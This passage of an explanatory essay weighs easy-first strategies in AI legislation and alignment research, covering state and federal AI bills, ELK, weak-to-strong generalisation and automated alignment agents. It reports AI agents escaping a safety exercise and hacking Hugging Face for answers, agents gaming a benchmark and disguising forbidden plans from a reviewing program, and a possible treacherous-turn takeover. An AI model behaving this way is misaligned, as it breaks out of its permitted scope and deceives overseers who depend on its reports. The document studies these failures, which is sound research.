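| Safety plan | Required | Required, and the firm must publish it | Required, and the firm must publish it | Required, and the firm must publish it |
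| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

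To get a law passed, both states dropped the rule against releasing a dangerous model. California also dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. Under SB 53, a company must publish its safety plan and can be fined for not following it, but the company decides what goes into the plan.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto doesn't explain the difference well. He said that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. But SB 53 also covers only the largest models, and its revenue test narrows its scope further. More likely, he or the companies objected to what SB 1047 would have required companies to do.

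Much of SB 1047 survived in SB 53, which has the same computing threshold, similar protection for employees who report dangers, and the same plan for a public computing cluster. Two of the groups that sponsored the first bill, Encode and Economic Security Action California, also sponsored the second. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency and incident reporting in June 2025, and Wiener built their advice into SB 53. New York then based much of its own law on SB 53.

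So experience did carry over, but from a harder bill that failed to an easier one that passed. People who want a ban would benefit more if experience with an easier law helped pass a harder one, which hasn't happened yet. From 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, which gives legislators a regular chance to strengthen the law but also lets companies push to weaken it.

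Advocates of transparency rules can reasonably argue that legislators need published plans and incident reports before they can write stricter laws. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can reply that a company could build it while fully complying with SB 53.

### The proposal to ban superintelligence

In the most prominent attempt to start with the hard problem, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders' announcement mentioned a recent attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles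 Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The bill would do four main things:

- ban superintelligence permanently;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a regulator has safety rules, with the pause covering systems that took more than 10^25 operations to train, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*;
- create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would have to approve advanced models;
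- make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Under Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The words "match or exceed" mean the bill would also ban AGI, despite its title. The press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence more narrowly, as AI that exceeds people in most domains.

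In March, Sanders had introduced a more modest bill to stop the construction of data centres until Congress enacted AI safeguards. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) doesn't present this as practice for a ban, but the public was better prepared for it. In the November midterms, voters decided on about 45 local measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them. Landes points out that they were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so their votes are little evidence of their views on superintelligence. Still, a community that blocks a data centre over electricity bills also slows AI slightly.

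In November, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported that the superintelligence bill was still in committee. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and said he would revive the bill in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), in the conservative outlet Townhall, objected that nobody can know what AI will become and that the data-centre moratorium could cause a recession. The worry about a recession is serious, but the point about uncertainty is weaker, because a law that waits for proof of an extinction risk may come too late.

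Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, he called it "a really important priority" for the new Congress and hoped it might attract Republicans, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

Casar's bill is narrower, but it may not be easier to pass. It would not create a new federal department or impose a general pause, but it would forbid companies from building AI that improves itself, which is one of the things they most want to do. They may fight this ban harder than any other provision in the larger bill. Passing Casar's bill would be more than practice for later laws, because the ban addresses a central part of the problem. AI that improves itself could leave people little time to correct a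 mistake.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for a similar ban, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes domestic prohibition as a first step towards an international agreement. Sobel's was a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law.

### Naming the warning signs

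*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban whatever could cause extinction, because a court could be sure that something met that definition only after the disaster. The lawyer recommends banning specific precursors, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically, and punishing violations regardless of intent.

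The post's model is nuclear control, which uses figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The comparison is imperfect because none of these figures is a treaty's definition of a banned weapon. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium amounts as guides to how much missing material matters, and the missile figures come from an informal agreement on exports. Still, the figures show the advantage of a number that both sides can measure.

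Sanders and Casar followed part of this advice. Their bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that has even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason's Del Schlangen objected that the bill describes a precursor as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it.

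Schlangen also noticed that the sponsors' press release claims today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If that is right, the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell. Its supporters might not mind, since they want a pause anyway. But the pause is supposed to end when safety rules exist, and the ban on precursors isn't set to end then. Someone who keeps a capable model on a home computer might also possess a forbidden system.

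The word "greatly" shows how hard it would be to turn a trait into a number. To prove that AI greatly accelerated a company's research, a prosecutor would need to know how fast the company would have gone without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attempted something similar in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The estimate is useful evidence for a policymaker, but a defence lawyer could dispute every step behind it.

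Computing power is much easier to measure, but the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that this amount halved about every eight months for language models. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 about 27 months later, so a fixed limit would soon miss systems it was meant to cover. The lawyer expects policymakers to choose computing limits anyway, and companies to find ways around them.

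A better rule would probably use a computing threshold to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which ones to forbid. Somebody would first have to develop tests good enough for a court to rely on. A 2025 bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have set up a federal programme to assess systems approaching superintelligence, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, but the full Senate never debated it. SB 53 might help a little, because it requires companies to publish how they decide whether a model has catastrophic capabilities.

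The best argument for an easier AI law as preparation for a harder one is that a testing law would give campaigners a usable test for self-improving AI, even if the people who wrote it never worked on a ban. A gain-of-function ban might teach campaigners how to lobby, but it would not give them that test.

### Action without a sequence

The US executive branch restricted leading models in 2026 without waiting for either kind of law. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* noted. According to an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the order gave the government access up to 30 days early and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

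The government also used compulsion that month. On 12 June it imposed the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline, which also covered a second Anthropic model. Both models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article concluded that a licensing system existed in practice, regardless of what the order said.

One agency had therefore taken a finished model off the market for 19 days, a stronger step than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It didn't need years of smaller AI laws first. The optimist in the 2022 thread had mentioned that export controls already covered some software, which proved more useful than the sceptics allowed. The department's experience of restricting chip sales since 2022 may have helped, which would suggest that practice is useful, but nobody had planned the chip rules as practice for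 restricting models.

The controls could disappear as quickly as they came. They also put few limits on what a company may build, since they targeted access to a finished model. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without that information, other governments can't copy the criteria and companies can't plan around them.

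### Whether modest laws provoked a backlash

The main argument against starting with easy AI laws comes from *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run*, which warns that an ineffective attempt would antagonise the industry and divide the parties. There is now some evidence about both risks.

The industry did fight back, as the warning predicted. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That November the fund chose Alex Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Bores had written the RAISE Act, a fairly modest law.

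But lobbying was growing before any of these laws existed. According to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, 648 organisations lobbied the federal government about AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million. Companies also lobby about energy, chips and defence contracts, so these totals don't measure how much of the lobbying was a response to safety bills.

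The companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that executives at several large developers had asked for rules, although their proposals fall well short of Sanders' ban. A modest law may help divide an industry, because some companies can support it without giving up their business.

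Attempts to override state AI laws give a similarly mixed picture. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on these laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (Congress Docket, 2025) proposed a temporary moratorium that September and went to committee. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. These efforts targeted hundreds of state measures on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring, so frontier safety laws were at most one cause.

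A simple party split does not easily explain the Senate vote or Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Nor does it easily explain why ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September 2026 to speed up bills on AI oversight. Axios reported that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, were united in opposing data centres.

Polls suggest that voters don't split neatly by party either. In an October column in The Atlantic, summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ in *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), Sanders cited figures showing that 91% of Americans think AI needs guardrails and 73% fear it could threaten humanity's survival. If about 45% of adults are Republicans or lean Republican, at least 80% of that group must want guardrails, even if everyone who disagrees belongs to it. By the same arithmetic, at least 40% of the group must fear for humanity's survival.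 Sanders chose these figures to support his case, and "guardrails" could mean anything from SB 53 to a ban.

The ban shows clearer signs of a split. Its two sponsors are leading progressives, and a Townhall opinion column presented Trump's veto as the only thing standing between the Democratic Party and the future of AI. One column is weak evidence, but it is the reaction that the warning anticipated, and it was provoked by a proposal that was far from modest.

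The split would hurt campaigners for a ban more than advocates of transparency. California and New York could pass their transparency laws with Democratic votes. A federal ban needs either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, which Democrats don't have. Unless many Republicans back a ban, its supporters will probably have to wait until a new president takes office in January 2029.

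## Starting alignment research with simpler problems

Alignment researchers also have to decide whether to start with easier problems. Nobody has a superintelligence to experiment on, so they all work on substitutes, and they disagree about which ones they can learn anything from.

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya advised students who can't solve a problem to try solving a related one first. In one of his examples, the problem is to find the diagonal of a rectangular box. A student who is stuck can start with the diagonal of a flat rectangle, which needs only Pythagoras' theorem. If the box measures 3 by 4 by 12, the diagonal of its base is 5. That line and the upright edge of 12 form another right-angled triangle, so the diagonal of the box is 13. Solving the easier problem gives the student both a number they need and the method for the last step. Pólya also warned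 that time spent on an easier problem may be wasted if it doesn't help solve the original one.

In alignment, an "easier problem" can mean three different things:

- **A simplified version** keeps the central difficulty and removes complications, such as limits on computing power.
- **A component** is a part of the full problem that somebody has to solve anyway, like the diagonal of the base.
- **A neighbouring problem** resembles the full one but lacks its central difficulty.

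A ban on gain-of-function research is a neighbouring problem to an AGI ban, since advocates could win an AGI ban without winning one on gain-of-function research. Researchers seldom describe their own work as a neighbouring problem, and most of the disputes below are about whether a given project is one.

### Removing the limits on computing power

For years MIRI asked how to solve parts of alignment on an imaginary computer with unlimited computing power. *Unbounded analysis*, an article about this method, explains it with the history of chess programs. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess move, unlike a step in a sum, doesn't follow necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal sequence of moves. No real computer could finish that search, and another 47 years passed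 before Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what a chess program had to do. Someone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about the task.

Yudkowsky made the same argument in his 2018 dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem". Its characters want to reach the Moon, and they have aeroplanes but not calculus or Newton's laws. One of them studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Nobody plans to travel by cannon, but she argues that anyone able to steer a rocket to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

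MIRI's equivalent of the cannonball was an AI that designs its own successor and wants the successor to keep its goals. In the trivial solution, the first AI simulates the second exactly and checks what it will do. This requires the first AI to be larger than the second, but the interesting question was how an AI could trust a successor at least as capable as itself. A simplified version that allows the trivial solution has therefore become a neighbouring problem. *Unbounded analysis* recommends watching for papers that are too easy to write, then stating exactly what the simplification left out and adding it as a requirement.

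An older MIRI essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, argued that if people could program a computer to reliably pursue one simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible, they would have finished a large share of alignment research.

Researchers studied the successor problem on paper for about nine years without reaching their goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares later regarded their own alignment research as a failure. Soares estimated that work of this kind, at the pace of the previous decade, would take a century to produce an adequate understanding of minds. The method did make some questions much more precise. But a simplified problem that keeps the central difficulty may be almost as hard as the original, which would remove much of the reason for starting with it.

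### Practising on models that know more than their trainers

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed practising alignment on AI models that were already better than some people at a particular task. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had learned from an enormous amount of text about illness and could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text plausibly, so it tended to answer like a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how people who know less than a model can get its best advice and tell whether they have.

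She called her suggested experiment "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between the abilities of two groups of people. For example, English speakers who know barely any French would try to train a model to translate between the two languages, with help from dictionaries or other AI models. Bilingual experts would then show how well the model could have done with good supervision.

Having experts check the work addresses a common objection. One commenter thought that any such project was doomed if it measured success entirely by human feedback, because people would reward work that looked good to them. In a sandwiching experiment, the experts can catch translations that only look good. Nobody will be able to check a superintelligence's work this way, so the experiment is easier than the real task in one important respect. But the novices still face the difficulty Cotra wanted to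 study, because they have to work without the experts' answers.

Cotra thought that engineers usually learn by building prototypes, and that serious problems would do less harm if they first appeared in models too weak to cause a catastrophe. She also expected more people to be able to do this work, because a good software engineer could retrain for it in six to twelve months, while MIRI's kind of theory seemed to require a rare talent.

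She conceded that her projects didn't address the most frightening possibility, a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well during training and seizes power once it can get away with it. She expected milder cases of treachery to appear first, which people could study. She later argued that naive training methods were likely to end in an AI takeover, but remained fairly optimistic about sandwiching.

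### The complaint that researchers avoid the hard part

Soares expected much less warning. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he argued that most alignment research had little to do with what he called the sharp left turn, a point at which an AI's abilities begin to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but the training that made it behave well does not carry over. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, but once human abilities grew rapidly through culture, people invented birth control.

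He reviewed about a dozen plans and asked whether each would help after such a turn. A plan to train AI to be truthful, for example, assumes that somebody can keep a very capable AI directed at a chosen goal. That problem was unsolved, and "truth" is a harder goal to specify than "diamond". He approved of research into what happens inside AI models, but thought the researchers were aiming for easier targets than the problem required. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he had written that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges that seemed most central to him.

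His exchange with Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman is the most direct argument about starting with easier problems. Armstrong and Gorman were working on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Suppose every smiling face in the training pictures has one word written on it and every sad face has another. The program could learn to sort by the faces or by the words, and the training data doesn't show which its makers wanted. Armstrong and Gorman's program identified both possibilities and prompted a person to label a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. Armstrong hoped to sell such methods to companies for ordinary AI and gradually improve them until they worked for AGI.

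Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, replied that a cautious image classifier and a safe AGI were as different as a safe bridge and a safe elevator. He also worried that calling the classifiers "aligned" would give the field a false sense of progress. Gorman agreed that AGI alignment wasn't just a larger version of the same problem, but said researchers had to reduce it to something they could start on today. Armstrong added that, after many years, they had gone as far as they could for now with philosophy and mathematics, and that the experiments had already improved their theory.

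Armstrong's answer is a reasonable defence of experiments and matches what happened to MIRI's theory, but it doesn't show that this experiment contains the central difficulty. Soares was happy for people to build the tool, though he couldn't see how it would help anyone make an AGI pursue a chosen concept at all.

Some people told Soares that they would change their minds later if language models turned out to be strangely bad at answering ethical questions. He objected that his theory did not predict this. If he and the optimists equally expect models to answer such questions well, good answers don't favour either view. This is a fair point, but it leaves his theory with few early tests, and his post did not try to argue for the sharp left turn in full. If AI systems instead gain most of their abilities gradually through training, work on present systems is much better practice than he allowed.

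In the same post, Soares repeated his advice to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI policy, so he didn't always object to starting with easier problems. For technical work, he advised that more people try the hard part, which he called "normally hard" and badly neglected.

### Designing for the worst case

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano described another way to work on a hard problem without having the system itself. He proposes a way of training an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the training leads the AI to deceive people and resist correction. If he can, he changes the method or drops it, even if the story is unlikely to happen. The stories can be very simple, because a method that has to work in every case must also work in the simple ones. Thinking of one failure is also quicker than finding out how real models usually behave.

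He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which he couldn't think of any such story. If he failed, he expected to learn which situations make alignment hard.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applied the method to a vault that guards a diamond. An AI runs the vault's machinery by predicting what the camera will show after each possible series of actions and picking a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI must have represented the trick somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the video. So the researchers want to train an extra part, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

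The obvious approach is to start with easy questions. People train the reporter on simple cases in which they can see exactly what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases they can't follow. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

| | How it answers | Simple cases | A trick nobody can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Converts the AI's own picture of events into human terms | Correct | "The diamond is gone" |
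| Human simulator | Works out what a person watching the video would believe | Correct | "The diamond is still there" |

Both reporters give the same answers throughout training, so researchers can't tell from perfect results on the easy questions which one they have. Mistakes by the human trainers make this problem worse, because the human simulator would copy them and score better than the other reporter.

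One idea in the contest that followed was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator always says that the diamond is there when the video looks fine, whereas an honest reporter sometimes says that it isn't. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, gave a counterexample in *ELK prize results*. A dishonest reporter could use the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the events that would fit the video, so its answers would vary a great deal without being honest. Before the contest, the centre had acknowledged in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could find a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of.

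The standard is so strict that it may reject methods that would work on any AI people actually build. Christiano accepted this risk. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no great theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theory and applied work to go on at the same time. Soares had another objection, that an AI might develop concepts the reporter couldn't interpret just as its abilities began to grow rapidly. A defender of the approach answered that this amounted to saying the problem might be unsolvable.

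### A weak model supervising a stronger one

In 2023 a team at OpenAI turned the problem of supervising a smarter system into an experiment that anyone with two language models could run. Most companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers, which works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human with a small model and the future superhuman AI with a large one. This has three steps:

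1. The researchers train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the supervisor, and it then labels new examples, making mistakes as it does so.
2. They train a large model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score, the ceiling, is an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The student could simply learn to copy the supervisor, mistakes included. But a large model has already learned a lot from its general training on text, so the labels may only need to indicate which task it should perform. The researchers measured how far the student got with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

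PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

In a made-up example, the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero. The PGR doesn't measure how much the remaining errors matter. With the same supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 80% means a score of 84%, so the student still gets 6 fewer answers right in every 100 than it would have with good supervision.

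The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, each with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
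| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Supervision in several smaller steps |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings, which added about 10 to 20 points |

Students almost always beat their supervisors, which is surprising and encouraging. But they did worst on the task closest to real alignment, predicting people's preferences. Companies use these predictions to train their chatbots. Plain training recovered only a tenth of the gap on this task, and the researchers did not know why it was so much harder than the language questions.

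People have long suggested aligning a slightly superhuman AI, using it to align a smarter one, and continuing upwards. Burns and colleagues tested a small-scale version of this easy-first plan by having a small model supervise a medium one, which supervised a larger one, and so on. This helped a lot in chess, where plain training worked well when the gap between supervisor and student was small and badly when it was large. It helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all with people's preferences. The researchers concluded that small steps alone would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

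The students did copy some mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language questions, but finding the peak required the correct answers, which a person supervising a superhuman AI wouldn't have. Oddly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones.

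### How the experiment differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues list two main differences, both of which probably make the results too optimistic. The first is that future models will be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human writing. Nothing in GPT-4's general training taught it to predict the errors of a smaller model. A superhuman student may therefore be able to imitate its human supervisors much more easily than these students could imitate theirs. If it did, it would tell people what they already believe, like the human simulator in the diamond vault example.

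The other difference is that people had already written down much of what the students needed to know. Simple science questions like those in the tests almost certainly appeared in the training text in some form. Human text contains no superhuman knowledge, so a model would have to acquire it some other way, and that knowledge may be harder to draw out. The researchers checked this with images, using AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to supervise a newer model that had learned from unlabeled pictures. The newer model still did considerably better than AlexNet.

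The experiment also leaves out an AI that deliberately hides what it can do, which Cotra's critics feared most. So weak-to-strong generalisation is a simplified version of the problem of learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes. For someone mainly worried about deception, it is closer to a related but different problem. The researchers described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in products.

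### Follow-up work to 2026

Later researchers mostly tried to explain the effect or to raise the score. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved limits on how well a student can do. The supervisor must be reasonably accurate, its confidence must roughly match its accuracy, and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. This is a problem for alignment because people are least likely to know how reliable they are on questions beyond their understanding.

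Several groups then worked on ignoring bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model could already answer, and used the model's own answers for those. Such a classifier would eventually have to work on new and harder problems, so the researchers trained one on a single set of science questions and tested it on other subjects, including mathematics, where it worked to some degree. *Trust Functions* (2026) noted that students with weak supervisors had still lagged behind models trained on correct answers. It presented a method for learning when to trust the supervisor, which it described as nearly lossless.

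A nearly lossless method would be a large improvement on the 2023 results. But researchers can measure the loss only on tasks whose correct answers they know, so a high score doesn't remove either of the differences that the OpenAI team listed.

The theory also lags behind the experiments. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analysed how weak labels can draw out features that a strong model has already learned. The proofs cover only part of the training of a simple network and do not extend to transformers, the design behind current language models. They also don't show whether the strong model stays as good at tasks the supervisor didn't label. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites work by other groups on using debate between models to help the supervisor, and on whether the effect survives misleading correlations in the data,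 which is the question Armstrong and Gorman were asking about the smiling faces.

### How research differs from campaigning

Researchers can work on easy and hard problems at the same time more readily than campaigners can. A legislature has time for only a few controversial bills, and a defeat may use up goodwill. A failed experiment mainly takes up the time of the people who ran it, and if they publish it, as the OpenAI team published its code, others can learn from it. In the break-even model, people who stay on the hard problem benefit from work on the easier one only if they learn from it, and publication makes that much more likely.

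Soares wrote that he would be fairly hopeful if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly unrelated plans, even if he doubted each one. If the plans were independent and each had a 2% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 87%. But if all hundred rely on the same false assumption, such as that good behaviour in training will last, they will all fail. Adding more easy projects of the same kind therefore helps much less than adding independent ones. Attention is also limited, and newcomers tend to choose problems on which they can show results.

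The larger danger in research is that people can use a successful technique before anyone knows how far it generalises. Training on human ratings is the best example. In 2020, Christiano led an early project that used it to teach a model to summarise Reddit posts. He was motivated by long-term alignment, and Cotra thought that comparable work would otherwise have taken at least another year or so. The technique became a core part of training ChatGPT. It solved the easier problem of making models helpful when people can judge their answers, which made the models worth selling.

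Cotra considered this risk in 2021. She estimated that the world was spending about a hundred times as much on AI as on the work she proposed, so each dollar spent on that work would have to attract about $100 of extra AI investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as that work. She thought this unlikely, but acknowledged that an exciting demonstration attracts more money than a written argument. The investment that followed ChatGPT makes the $100 figure look less implausible. A company may also release a stronger model sooner, or give it more freedom, because it believes it can supervise the model, even if its only evidence is a high score on questions whose answers people already knew.

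## Whether fixing measurable failures helps with harder ones

In 2026 AI agents began to do some alignment research. They quickly corrected misbehaviour that a benchmark can measure, so it is an obvious easy case to start with. Several studies from that year give some idea of how far these corrections carry over to problems with no benchmark.

### Agents that correct known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, try to fix ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Others included deception, leaks of personal information, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The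 agents tried to fix these failures in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see each other's scores and code, but they were not allowed to copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on benchmark questions.

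On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. So agents couldn't succeed by doing well on one benchmark and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

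The agents made progress on all ten failures. For every failure, the best method also improved on the original model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced misbehaviour in longer conversations designed to provoke it. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. So a correction can carry over well to new tests of the same failure, provided the agents optimised for more than one benchmark.

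For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while passing the check for damage, which isn't surprising for untested methods. The comparison is better evidence for the value of easy testing than for who has better ideas. A second experiment provides better evidence about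 the ideas themselves. In it, 30 runs that each started from a human suggestion did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

The agents still relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach from the existing literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. People had also picked the failures and built the benchmarks, whereas a new kind of failure would have no existing literature or benchmark.

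Another experiment came closer to the task of aligning a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was nearly as capable as the model it was training, so the capability gap was much smaller than the widest ones in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. The audit also covered only the failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

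Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, which they excluded. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan so that the program reviewing it would not recognize it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar problems in three projects at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled output, and researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. The agents also tended to raise the metric they were assigned in ways that missed the point of the task.

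### Judging research proposals

Much alignment research has no metric to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this makes automating the research dangerous even if no AI sabotages it. Automated researchers could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People would then trust the next model because of those flawed results.

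Before anyone can check such research, someone has to decide which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that decision. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments, in answer to questions mostly derived from real proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each group of proposals went to four researchers, who scored them independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

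Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that an expert would agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

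The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. On so few pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely better than guessing. Newer models did not clearly improve. Claude Opus 5, for example, came out after Fable 5 but scored within that range.

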